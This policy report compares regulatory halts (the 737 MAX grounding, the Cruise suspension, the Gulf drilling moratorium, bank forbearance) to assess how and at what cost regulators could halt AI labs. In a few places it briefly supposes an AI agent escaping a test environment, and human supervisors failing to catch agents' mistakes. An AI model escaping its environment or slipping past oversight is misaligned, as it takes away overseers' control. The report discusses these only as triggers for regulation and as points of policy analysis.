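Regulatory forbearance is a more plausible explanation for the FAA's failure to ground the MAX from November 2018 to March 2019 than for the three-day delay that followed. During those four months, the FAA knew that MCAS had pushed the Lion Air aircraft's nose down, and it had decided that a redesign was necessary. A second crash killed 157 people at the end of that period, whereas nobody died on a MAX during the three-day delay.

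Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more MAXs in that period. Pausing deliveries would have limited the risk without cancelling any existing flights, much as a training halt would leave existing AI models in use. A pause would have hurt Boeing more than travellers. Concern for the public therefore explains the FAA's decision to leave existing aircraft in service better than its decision to let deliveries continue.

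Like the FAA, foreign regulators let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, even those with no stake in Boeing. This counts against the view that national interest held the FAA back, since we might then expect another regulator to have acted. But it is only weak evidence that the FAA was right, because foreign regulators relied heavily on its judgement of American aircraft and did not have its internal forecast. They may only have been following the FAA's decision.

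Ignorance and optimism could explain most of what the FAA did in these months. Its forecast assumed that pilots would be competent and the repair quick, and Boeing had not disclosed the test that cast doubt on the first assumption. The agency may have believed what it was told. But officials who would find a grounding politically painful have less reason to question a forecast that makes one unnecessary. The committee's evidence does not show any official deciding that the MAX should be grounded and then keeping it flying to protect Boeing.

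The FAA expected the repair in July 2019 but did not clear the MAX until 18 November 2020, 20 months after the grounding. During the grounding, further faults emerged in the aircraft's wiring and flight computers, and Boeing found rags and tools in the fuel tanks of about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected. The grounding therefore had greater safety benefits, and cost more, than anyone could have calculated at the start. In March 2019, officials had to consider an order that would last until someone could show that the aircraft was safe, so they could not choose a three-day grounding while they waited for data.

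### What the FAA lost abroad

Before 2019, other regulators generally accepted the FAA's judgment on aircraft built in the United States. In March 2019 they rejected it within two days, and they did not simply defer to the FAA again when it cleared the MAX. Boeing's new chief executive, David Calhoun, told employees that the worldwide return would "continue to be paced by the timing of other global regulators", FlightGlobal reported. Europe's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021 after its own assessment. China's did not clear it until December 2021, though strained relations with Washington may have contributed to the delay.

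Foreign authorities also started asking the FAA about particular defects. In May 2020, the FAA's Seattle office recorded several messages about the debris in the fuel tanks, including one from the European regulator. The FAA also began checking the MAX's design changes itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing.

No one can say how much of this loss came from the three-day delay. The discovery that the FAA had approved MCAS without understanding it would have damaged the agency's reputation even if it had grounded the MAX on the first day. But the delay probably made things worse, because the FAA was defending an aircraft it had approved. Like the bank supervisor in Morrison and White's model, the FAA risked exposing its own earlier mistake by acting, but keeping the MAX flying did not prevent it from losing foreign regulators' trust.

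### What carries over to AI

The United States is the home regulator for most of the leading AI labs, as it is for Boeing. The same government therefore has both the power to stop a dangerous product and a national interest in its success. A home regulator that has tested and approved a product also has a reputation to protect. This could become a problem for CAISI if people come to see its tests of AI models as a form of approval.

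The closest parallel with AI is probably the regulator's dependence on the firm's data. Boeing held the simulator result that might have changed the FAA's forecast and presented the comparison that led to the grounding. An AI lab likewise controls the logs of what its models did, the results of its internal tests and most of the expertise needed to interpret them. A regulator that waits for decisive evidence may therefore be waiting for the lab to supply it. Boeing supplied its comparison promptly on 13 March, but two aircraft had already crashed. A lab might also supply its evidence promptly but only after serious harm had occurred.

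Safety calculations for AI can also contain an assumption like the one about pilots. If a lab argues that its agents are safe because human supervisors will catch their mistakes, its estimate of the danger depends on how often the supervisors succeed. The MAX forecast shows how much a wrong figure can matter. A lab could also follow every rule, as Boeing apparently did according to the FAA's draft review of MCAS, and still release something dangerous.

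After the MAX inquiry, the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions, including whether to ground a fleet. A similar rule would be easy to adopt for AI and would fill a gap in the Kill Switch Act, which would let officials decide against issuing an order without explaining why.

An AI halt would differ greatly from the MAX grounding, however, and most of the differences would make it harder. An airliner crash is a public event with an agreed death toll. Investigators had wreckage, satellite tracks and flight recorders, and within three days they could connect the two accidents to one system. A dangerous AI model might cause harm that people dispute for months, or its danger might appear only in tests. Officials would then have to act on evidence more like the FAA's December forecast than the March crash, and the forecast did not lead the FAA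 to ground the MAX.

The FAA's legal power was also clear, while an official who tried to halt an AI firm under an older statute could expect a lawsuit. Airbus, Boeing's European rival, stood to gain most from Boeing's trouble, so nobody could plausibly argue that grounding the MAX would give China a military advantage.

Finally, foreign regulators could ground most of the fleet without the FAA. Foreign airlines flew 313 of the 387 MAXs in service, and their regulators' decisions to ground them left the United States isolated. A foreign government could block its residents from using an American AI model, but it could not stop the developer from training the next one in the United States or using it internally.

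## When have American regulators stopped a major domestic product or industry quickly?

The 737 MAX became a standard example of a regulator going easy on a national champion because the FAA was slow to act, so it is a poor guide to how regulators usually behave. Suppose regulators face 20 serious safety cases involving major companies and act promptly in 18, but people die during the delay in one of the other two. Congress investigates that case and the press covers it for years, while the public forgets most of the 18 within months. Anyone who generalizes from the famous case will wrongly conclude that regulators are usually timid.

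American officials have grounded two Boeing aircraft types, suspended a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, and stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. These cases show that officials sometimes stop a major domestic business, but estimating how often would require a full list of the occasions when they had grounds to do so, including those when they did nothing. That list would be hard to compile because a halt that officials consider and reject may leave no public trace. A list of only the halts that happened is biased because it omits every case in which pressure prevented one.

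### Two aircraft and a taxi fleet

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, then the company's newest airliner. One caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston on 7 January, and another forced an emergency landing in Japan on 16 January. Nobody died. The FAA grounded American 787s that day, nine days after the first failure. Its emergency airworthiness directive barred the planes from flying until airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method. As Perez notes, airlines did not have to wait for the accident investigation to finish. The FAA approved Boeing's new battery design in April, about three months after the order.

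Grounding the 787 was fairly easy for the FAA. United was the only American airline flying it, and had six. The two Japanese airlines with the largest fleets had already stopped flying theirs, so the FAA did not have to move first. Boeing had more to lose, since it could not deliver new aircraft until it had fixed the battery.

The FAA moved even faster in 2024. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Again nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug until they were inspected. It approved an inspection method on 24 January, and airlines began flying the aircraft again two days later. Boeing compensated Alaska for its losses, which the airline put at about $150 million. The officials involved knew that the delay in 2019 had damaged the FAA's reputation,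 which may partly explain why they acted quickly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles took longer to act against Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Its order concerned the car's software and also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

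The suspension had no end date, and Cruise never resumed driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, though the suspension was only one of Cruise's problems. Passengers lost much less because a rival, Waymo, kept its taxis running in San Francisco. The suspension was also legally simple, since the state only had to withdraw the permit Cruise needed to operate without drivers, and AI labs hold no comparable permit.

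### The Gulf drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for almost three months. In early May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, froze applications for new offshore drilling permits. On 28 May, 38 days after the explosion, he suspended drilling of new deepwater wells, including 33 already under way, for six months. He acted under offshore-leasing rules that allow a suspension when an activity threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm.

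The order stopped one activity across a whole industry but not the industry's output. According to the federal inter-agency report *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), it did not apply to 591 deepwater wells that were already producing or to more than 4,500 wells in shallow water. This kept the immediate loss of oil small. Officials expected production to fall by 31,000 barrels a day late in 2010 and 82,000 in 2011, too little to affect the world price. Fewer than 10,000 of the Gulf's 80,000 offshore workers worked on the affected rigs. A training halt that covered every AI lab would similarly stop one activity without stopping the industry's output.

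Salazar's justification for the order had weak support. The safety report behind it claimed that seven outside experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month moratorium. According to the main appeal ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), an inspector general found that White House officials had inappropriately modified the report after the review. Political staff had intervened to strengthen the case for a halt, which is the opposite of what the reluctance thesis predicts.

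Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied vessels to the drillers, sued on 7 June with about 40 other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman issued a preliminary injunction against what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". He objected that the government had treated every deepwater rig as dangerous because one had failed. An official who halted every AI lab after an accident at one could expect the same objection.

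The injunction made the first order unenforceable, but the prospect of another kept the rigs idle. Salazar announced on the day of the injunction that he would issue a new order. At a meeting six days later, an assistant secretary repeated this to industry representatives, one of whom understood him to mean that they should not spend money on resuming work. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, partly because it saw no sign that drilling was about to resume.

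On 12 July Salazar withdrew the May order and replaced it with one that Southwick describes as the same "in scope and substance", but supported by fuller reasons and more evidence. One reason, which partly addressed Feldman's objection, was that the Deepwater Horizon spill was using all the available oil-containment equipment, so even an unlikely second blowout would have been very hard to control. A shared shortage like that can justify stopping every operator without assuming that each is as careless as the worst. The new order was to run until 30 November, but Salazar could lift it sooner if drillers and regulators had dealt adequately with safety, containment and spill response. He lifted it on 12 October.

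Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011. JURIST's *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium* (2011) quotes him as writing that each step the department took after the injunction "showcases its defiance". He later awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013) records that the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed him two to one in April 2013. Southwick, writing for the majority, agreed that the department had set out at once to avoid the injunction's effect. But Feldman had forbidden it only to enforce the May order, so issuing another did not violate the injunction. A determined government can therefore outlast an early defeat in court, at least when the judge has faulted its reasoning without denying its power to act.

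The administration knew the halt would be unpopular. President Obama had announced plans to open more of the Gulf to drilling only weeks before the explosion. Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana senator from his own party, testified in July that the moratorium had "created a second economic disaster for the Gulf Coast", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. An internal memo forecast heavy effects on employment, as CTV News' *23,000 workers affected by Gulf of Mexico drilling ban* reported, but Salazar still issued the second order within days. But oil was still pouring into the Gulf at the time, and allowing similar wells to go ahead might have hurt the administration more than stopping them. In the earlier model's terms, the net political cost of this halt may have been small or even negative.

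### How many jobs did it cost?

In *The Moratorium and the Damage Done*, Perez cites a law-journal article, Hale (2018), for a loss of roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs. In September 2010, the government estimated the loss at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, most of it temporary.

Government economists interviewed rig operators and found that the operators had kept most of their crews, with average employment on the rigs down by about 2,000. They estimated that drillers' spending fell by $1.8 billion over six months. They then applied a multiplier, which converts a drop in one industry's spending into job losses among its suppliers and the shops where its workers spend their wages. A standard multiplier would have given about 20,000 lost jobs. The economists assumed that a temporary halt would have only 40 to 60 percent of that effect, which produced the range they published.

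Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* objects that this assumption accounts for most of the reduction from the Interior Department's earlier forecast of 23,000 lost jobs. The objection is fair. Most workers were still being paid, so the economists had good reason to expect a smaller effect, but they admitted they did not know how much smaller. The administration also had an obvious interest in a low figure, while its opponents had an interest in a high one. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, promoted an estimate of 19,536 lost jobs by Joseph Mason of Louisiana State University in *New Study* (2010). Kreutzer (2010), in *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that consistent reasoning would have led the government to an estimate between 20,000 and 40,000.

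All of these were forecasts. The best later measurement of the moratorium's effect on jobs is *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014) by Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist who had worked on energy policy in the Obama White House. Aldy compared employment in the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on offshore drilling with employment in inland counties across the Gulf states. Using data from 2010 alone, he found that employment in the five parishes rose about 1.2 percent, or some 3,000 jobs, relative to the inland counties. When he used data from 2008 onward to allow for seasonal patterns, he found no measurable change.

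The moratorium may still have done economic harm. BP had spent nearly $10 billion on the clean-up by mid-September, much of it in the same region, and Aldy's method cannot separate the jobs this spending created from those the moratorium removed. He also found some evidence of decline in the businesses that support drilling. Other evidence suggests that the losses were modest. Only five of the 46 rigs in the Gulf had left by 10 September. BP had set aside $100 million for rig workers laid off because of the moratorium, but the fund paid about $11 million to 755 people over two rounds, even after it opened to workers in supporting trades. Aldy suggests that rig owners waited because the moratorium might end early. If so, uncertainty about how long a halt will last can sometimes reduce the losses it causes.

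His employment data end in October 2010, but the industry kept reporting harm after that. Perez, again citing Hale, reports that deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent and that two drillers later went bankrupt. A year after the moratorium ended, an oil executive told the House Natural Resources Committee (2011) that 11 rigs had left and that $6.3 billion in spending had been lost as a result. Permitting also slowed in shallow water, where the explicit ban had lasted less than a month. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore slowdown, like other intrusions, erodes employment*, an industry-sponsored study counted six permits for new wells in the five months after the accident, compared with 10 to 15 a month before it.

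Part of the gap between 12,000 and 60,000 may therefore come from what each figure covers. The government counted the effects of a six-month order, while a critic might add the years of slower permitting that followed. But regulators would probably have tightened the rules after such a spill even without a moratorium, so it is hard to attribute all of the later slowdown to it. Even with those years included, 60,000 looks high, because the whole oil and gas industry in the Gulf states, including support services, employed about 110,000 people in April 2010, and about 9,000 of them worked on the rigs the moratorium covered. The federal range is more plausible for the moratorium itself, though the true figure could be somewhat higher.

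### What the quick halts share

All four halts followed an incident that officials could not ignore, and in each case the regulator already had the power it needed. The scale of the harm does not explain the speed. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 a day after an accident that killed nobody, while Salazar took 38 days to suspend drilling after one that killed 11.

The speed of each halt corresponds better to how much the order covered. Each FAA order applied to one aircraft type with one suspect part, and the Cruise suspension applied to one company. The drilling order applied to every operator in deep water, took the longest, and was the only one a judge blocked. The FAA could also tell airlines what work would end the grounding, or that an approved method would follow. Cruise had a much vaguer condition to meet, since it had to satisfy a regulator that had accused it of misrepresentation. Officials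 are probably more willing to order a halt when it is clear how it can end, and companies have less reason to fight it.

Four hand-picked cases can suggest such conditions but cannot establish them. The same agency ordered the two quickest halts, so their speed could just as easily be due to aviation's long experience with groundings as to the narrowness of the orders. A proper test would also include cases where the conditions held but nobody ordered a halt, such as the months after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA let the MAX keep flying.

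Regulators may also have a less disruptive remedy than a halt. In December 2023 the federal road-safety agency recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. As Perez describes, the recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. AI developers can often change a model's safeguards in the same way, which gives officials a defensible reason to ask for a fix before they consider a halt. Doing so is good judgement rather than leniency only if the fix works.

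## Why do regulators go easy on the largest banks, and does the same logic apply to AI firms?

Bank supervisors, like car-safety regulators, usually ask for problems to be fixed before they halt anything. They tell a weak bank to raise money or cut its risks, and they give it time. If the time runs out and the supervisor still does nothing, this is called regulatory forbearance. Economists have studied it for decades, so banking has statistical evidence from many comparable cases, which aviation and offshore drilling lack. There is fairly strong evidence that politics delays bank closures, but weaker evidence that the very largest banks get the gentlest treatment.

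### How delay makes a loss bigger

A bank is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, but it can stay open by using new deposits to pay old debts until the government steps in. Deposit insurance makes this easy, because customers who expect to get their money back have no reason to withdraw it.

The supervisor has several reasons to delay stepping in. If it closes the bank, the insurance fund must pay at once, and people may ask why nobody acted sooner. The failure may also spread to other banks (contagion) if depositors panic or if those banks had lent to the closed one. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) model a supervisor who weighs the short-term reputational, political and fiscal damage from acting early against the risk of a wider crisis later.

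Meanwhile the bank's owners have an incentive to gamble. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 95, so that closing it today would cost the insurer 5. If it stays open, its owners can make a loan with a one-in-four chance of raising the assets to 105 and a three-in-four chance of cutting them to 85. The loan would reduce the assets to 90 on average, but the owners would keep 5 if it paid off, and the insurer would lose 15 if it didn't. The insurer's expected loss therefore rises from 5 to 0.75 × 15 = 11.25.

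Supervisors have even more reason to wait when many banks are in trouble at once. *Too many to fail*, a Bank of England working paper, explains that healthy banks can buy a few failed rivals but not a large number of them. If too many fail, the regulator does better to rescue some banks than to liquidate them all. Bankers can foresee this, so they have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors.

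Regulators are sometimes right to wait, as in Morrison and White's model. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* accepts occasional forbearance by sophisticated regulators, but recommends giving less discretion to those who have poor information or whose interests differ more from the public's.

### The savings-and-loan crisis

American savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, the thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the federal agency that insures bank deposits, 415 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about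 $25 billion, far more than the $6.3 billion in the thrifts' insurance fund.

The regulator lowered its standards instead. Between 1980 and 1982 it cut the capital (assets minus debts) that thrifts had to hold from 5% to 3% of insured deposits. It also let them count increases in the market value of their own premises as capital. Many officials thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

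Rates did fall, and some thrifts recovered. But *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, reviewed the research and found that most of the troubled ones did not. The thrifts that failed later in the decade had more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985, and many owners had made increasingly speculative investments in the hope of becoming solvent again. The clean-up eventually cost about $160 billion.

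Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office studied 1,130 thrifts and concluded that delay had cost $66 billion in 1990 dollars. That was more than half of the $127 billion bill for those thrifts, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. His estimate is better than subtracting $25 billion from $160 billion, which would exaggerate the cost of delay because the later figure includes thrifts that became insolvent after 1982. Thomson cites one study, by George Benston and Mike Carhill, that found forbearance was not particularly costly, but most research contradicts it.

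The regulator had no choice about some of the delay, because it could not have closed hundreds of thrifts with $6.3 billion and Congress did not provide new money until 1987. But the looser accounting rules hid the problem from the public and made it easier for politicians to avoid paying. In 1987 five senators who had received $1.3 million in contributions from Charles Keating, the chairman of Lincoln Savings, also intervened in the regulator's investigation of his thrift. Lincoln collapsed two years later, costing the government more than $3 billion.

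### Elections, weak neighbours and local regulators

Elections don't change a bank's finances, so a supervisor who cares only about solvency should be as willing to close a bank before an election as after it. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, tested this with the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging markets. From 1994 to 2000, governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks in the sample. They were much less likely to do so before an election than after it, even when the study adjusted for the economy and each bank's condition.

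In *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, Liu and Ngo (2014) found a similar pattern in the United States. Using 1,966 failures between 1976 and 2010, they estimated that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. The whole effect came from states where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature.

The 45% figure, however, depends on statistical adjustments. In Liu and Ngo's longer count, which starts in 1934, 941 banks failed in the 12 months before an election and 963 in the 12 months after. Outside the crises of 1986–92 and 2007–10, 236 banks failed before elections and 386 after. During the crises, more banks failed before elections than after. Politicians may be able to delay an isolated failure more easily than a wave of them, though the timing of the crises could also explain the reversal. SUERF's *Less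 bank failures before presidential elections in Russia* found only mixed evidence that elections affect bank failures there.

Liu and Ngo describe a case in which politicians delayed a seizure. In January 2009 the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a Cleveland thrift that had missed a deadline to raise capital, but a local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop it. The FDIC seized the thrift 11 months later, and the failure cost the FDIC's insurance fund $2 billion. By then AmTrust's common equity had fallen by $667 million in a year, to $276 million.

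Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, used their emerging-market data to test whether the health of other banks also affected whether a government closed or took over a bank. The rate of closures and takeovers was 15 to 40% higher in countries where the other banks were fairly strong (at the 75th percentile of health) than in countries where they were fairly weak (at the 25th). If a bank had a 10% chance of closure or takeover in a given year when other banks were weak, its chance would be 11.5 to 14% when they were strong.

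Fear of contagion would be a good reason for this leniency, but Brown and Dinç found no evidence for it. Banks that had borrowed more from other banks were not treated more leniently, although annual accounts are a poor measure of such borrowing because the loans often last only one night. The effect was stronger where the government had a large budget deficit, which suggests that governments were partly delaying the expense of dealing with failing banks.

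The effect was also stronger for larger banks. Governments were less likely to take over or close a country's three largest banks, but Brown and Dinç do not treat this as proof that those banks were too big to fail, because their sample contains only large banks and omits milder measures such as emergency loans.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses perhaps the best method for separating a bank's condition from its supervisor's attitude. In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months, and rate them from 1 (best) to 5. A fixed schedule determines which examiner inspects a bank, so neither should systematically see banks in worse condition. Yet between 1996 and 2010 federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. Within the same bank over time, a switch from a state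 to a federal examiner worsened the rating by about a third of a standard deviation.

State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and states with more lenient examiners later had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks. The study provides little direct evidence about giant banks, since the average bank in the sample had assets of less than $200 million in 1996. But the results suggest that regulators go easier on a firm when they are closer to the people who depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's proposal to let California's attorney general seek the suspension of a model. However, California did suspend Cruise, which was also based in San Francisco.

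### HSBC and the fear of a criminal charge

The best-documented case of leniency toward a giant bank is that of HSBC, which was financially healthy at the time. In December 2012 it admitted that it had failed to maintain proper controls against money laundering. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. HSBC paid $1.92 billion, and the Justice Department agreed to drop criminal charges if the bank complied with the terms of the settlement for five years.

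A conviction for money laundering would have obliged a federal regulator to consider revoking the subsidiary's charter, so a criminal case could have led to a halt order. *Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used Treasury records to reconstruct the decision not to prosecute. The Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution. The report concluded that senior officials declined because they feared a global financial disaster. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had written to the chairman of the Federal Reserve to warn of the danger to financial stability.

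In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some banks had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them", because a charge might harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later he told the House Judiciary Committee that banks were "not too big to jail".

The HSBC decision is an unusually clear example of regulators' reluctance to act against the largest banks, since officials had grounds to act and the records show why they did not. But the reason they gave was harm to the public, not to themselves. They also had in mind the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which employed about 28,000 people in the United States when prosecutors charged it in 2002 and collapsed within months.

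Later cases suggest that the officials overestimated the danger. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2014, and neither collapsed as a result. Prosecutors had first asked bank regulators whether the banks would lose their licences if they pleaded guilty. This let prosecutors punish the banks without causing a closure that would have threatened everyone else. Prosecutors could have tried the same approach with HSBC in 2012.

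### Rules that limit the supervisor's discretion

In 1991, Congress responded to the thrift crisis with a system called prompt corrective action. As a bank's capital falls through a series of fixed levels, its regulator must impose increasingly severe restrictions. Once the bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, the regulator generally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator. Thomson welcomed the rules as a way to make regulators accountable for waiting.

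After the 2008 financial crisis, governments imposed new rules on the largest banks. Each must write a resolution plan, or living will, that explains how it could fail without a rescue. Systemically important banks must also hold extra capital, and this surcharge rises with a bank's size and its connections to other banks. The American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* concludes that the American reforms reduced but did not eliminate the perception that some banks are too big to fail.

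Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 showed that regulators could still act too late. The bank had lost heavily on its bonds when interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratios. It therefore counted as well capitalised until depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and prompt corrective action never began. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. When the bank failed, the government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, even though the bank was not large enough to face the strictest rules.

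Credit Suisse was subject to these remedies, including a resolution plan and a capital surcharge, and its main capital ratio was about 14%, well above the minimum. When customers withdrew their money, the Swiss government set the plan aside and arranged a sale to UBS, with public guarantees. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised the regulator for a 2017 concession on how the bank calculated its capital. Without the concession, Credit Suisse would have fallen short of its requirements by 2022. The remedies did not stop the regulator from easing the rules for a national champion, or the government from avoiding the planned procedure in an emergency.

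### Do AI labs resemble banks?

Contagion is the best reason to spare a bank, but it mostly does not apply to AI labs. Halting one lab would not start a run on the others, which would probably gain its customers. A halt could raise doubts about the others if the dangerous model relied on a training method that every lab uses, but those doubts would be justified, whereas a bank panic can bring down sound banks. Investors might still pull out of the whole sector, which could matter a great deal given how much money has gone into AI.

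AI can also spread trouble through its users. Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that financial firms might come to depend on the same few models and sources of data, and so make the same mistakes at once. The damage from halting a model's deployment would likewise depend on how many businesses relied on it and how fast they could switch to another.

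David Sacks argued against treating AI labs like banks in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's borrowing. He ruled out a bailout because the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models: "If one fails, others will take its place." He was talking about bankruptcy, but his argument applies equally to halts, because it implies that the remaining developers could also replace a lab that officials order to stop.

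Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that his company should be allowed to fail if it made bad decisions. But he had recently told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government becomes a kind of insurer of last resort for anything big enough, as it had in financial crises. Altman later explained that he meant disasters caused by AI, such as a large cyberattack, not his company's losses. On that view, the public would still bear the cost if a lab took too much risk, as it did with the thrifts. A lab that has fallen behind its rivals might gamble as an insolvent thrift does and release a model before testing it properly, because it would keep the profits from success and bear only part of the harm from failure.

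Sacks's argument works best when only one lab is in trouble. Business customers can often switch to a rival's model, though they may have to test and adjust their own software first. If officials halted three of the five labs, the remaining two might lack the computing power to serve everyone, much as a few healthy banks cannot buy many failed ones. Labs that use similar methods may well become dangerous at about the same time. There would then be too many to halt at once, even if each was small enough to halt on its own. A lab might therefore feel safer taking a risk that its competitors were also taking.

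Prompt corrective action relies on a capital ratio, a single number with a legal definition. Regulators have no such number for AI, because experts dispute what safety tests show. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal and state examiners disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that leaves most to judgement. If AI supervisors must rely mainly on judgement, they will have more room for leniency than bank supervisors do.

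The banking record makes this difference look somewhat smaller. Thrift regulators changed the definition of capital when too many thrifts would have failed the test, and Silicon Valley Bank's ratios looked healthy days before it closed. A law on AI could use triggers that are easier to verify than danger, such as a missed deadline for reporting an incident or an agent's escape from a test environment. These triggers would miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, but they would make it easier to see when a regulator had failed to act, especially if Congress wrote the definitions and the regulator could not relax them.

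Regulators could probably stop part of a frontier lab's work more easily than part of a bank's. Closing a bank rarely ends service to its customers. In 34 of the 40 cases that Brown and Dinç studied, the government took the bank over and kept it running. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had access to their money by the next working day. But to keep the service going, officials have to find a buyer or run the bank themselves, often over a weekend. A training halt at an AI lab would leave its service running under the same management. If the danger lay in a model already on sale, officials could order the lab to return customers to an older version.

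Labs could prepare for a halt by writing the equivalent of a resolution plan, with instructions for moving hospitals and other essential users to a substitute. Credit Suisse's plan went unused when it was needed, so a regulator would want to rehearse the switch before relying on it. Even a partial halt that stopped only training could eventually disrupt users. Investors value a lab largely for its future models, so a long training halt could leave it unable to raise the money it needs to keep its existing models running.

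## How much would a halt cost the economy?

If a halted lab runs short of money, its investors suffer first. The wider cost depends on who buys the lab's services, how easily they can switch to another provider, and how much other spending relies on the lab's growth. Judging by the figures for 2026, stopping one lab's sales for a few weeks would probably cost the American economy little, though it could hurt some customers badly. A long training halt at every lab could cost much more, mostly by removing the reason to build new data centres.

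### What the labs sell, and to whom

The best revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and from an amended version a week later. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to 30 September, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. About $17 billion of the 2026 revenue came in the third quarter, or $1.3 billion a week.

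Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers, including over half of the Fortune 500, had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. These numbers measure how many businesses use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, but not how much they depend on it. For a Fortune 500 company, $100,000 is a trivial expense. The roughly 250 customers that spent at least $10 million probably have more to lose. The five largest supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a deployment halt would hit a few companies especially hard.

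Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, which presumably reduced that share. Even a small contract can pay for important work. Across the economy, the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

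OpenAI's revenue is less certain. In September 2026 Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a run rate that projects current sales over a full year. A report in August had put the figure just over $40 billion. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) says that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, which is compatible with the higher figure only if their revenues are close.

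### A week without OpenAI

If OpenAI's revenue is $70 billion a year, a halt on all its sales would cost it about $1.35 billion a week. If its revenue is $40 billion, the loss would be about $770 million a week. The American economy produces roughly $600 billion of goods and services a week, so even the higher figure is about 0.2% of output, and some of OpenAI's customers are abroad. A halt on training would not reduce this revenue immediately, but it would delay the products that OpenAI hoped to sell later.

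Lost revenue is a poor measure of what society loses. Suppose OpenAI's customers pay $1.35 billion a week for work worth $2.7 billion to them. When the service stops, they move 80% of the work to other labs and get 10% less value from it, a loss of about $220 million. The other 20% of the work stops, a loss of $540 million. The total loss is about $760 million, just over half of OpenAI's lost revenue, because most of that revenue goes to rivals.

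But if officials halted every lab at once, the same customers would have no substitute and would lose the full $2.7 billion, twice what they had been paying. (These invented figures ignore the computing costs that the labs would save.) The cost of a deployment halt therefore depends more on the available substitutes than on the size of the lab.

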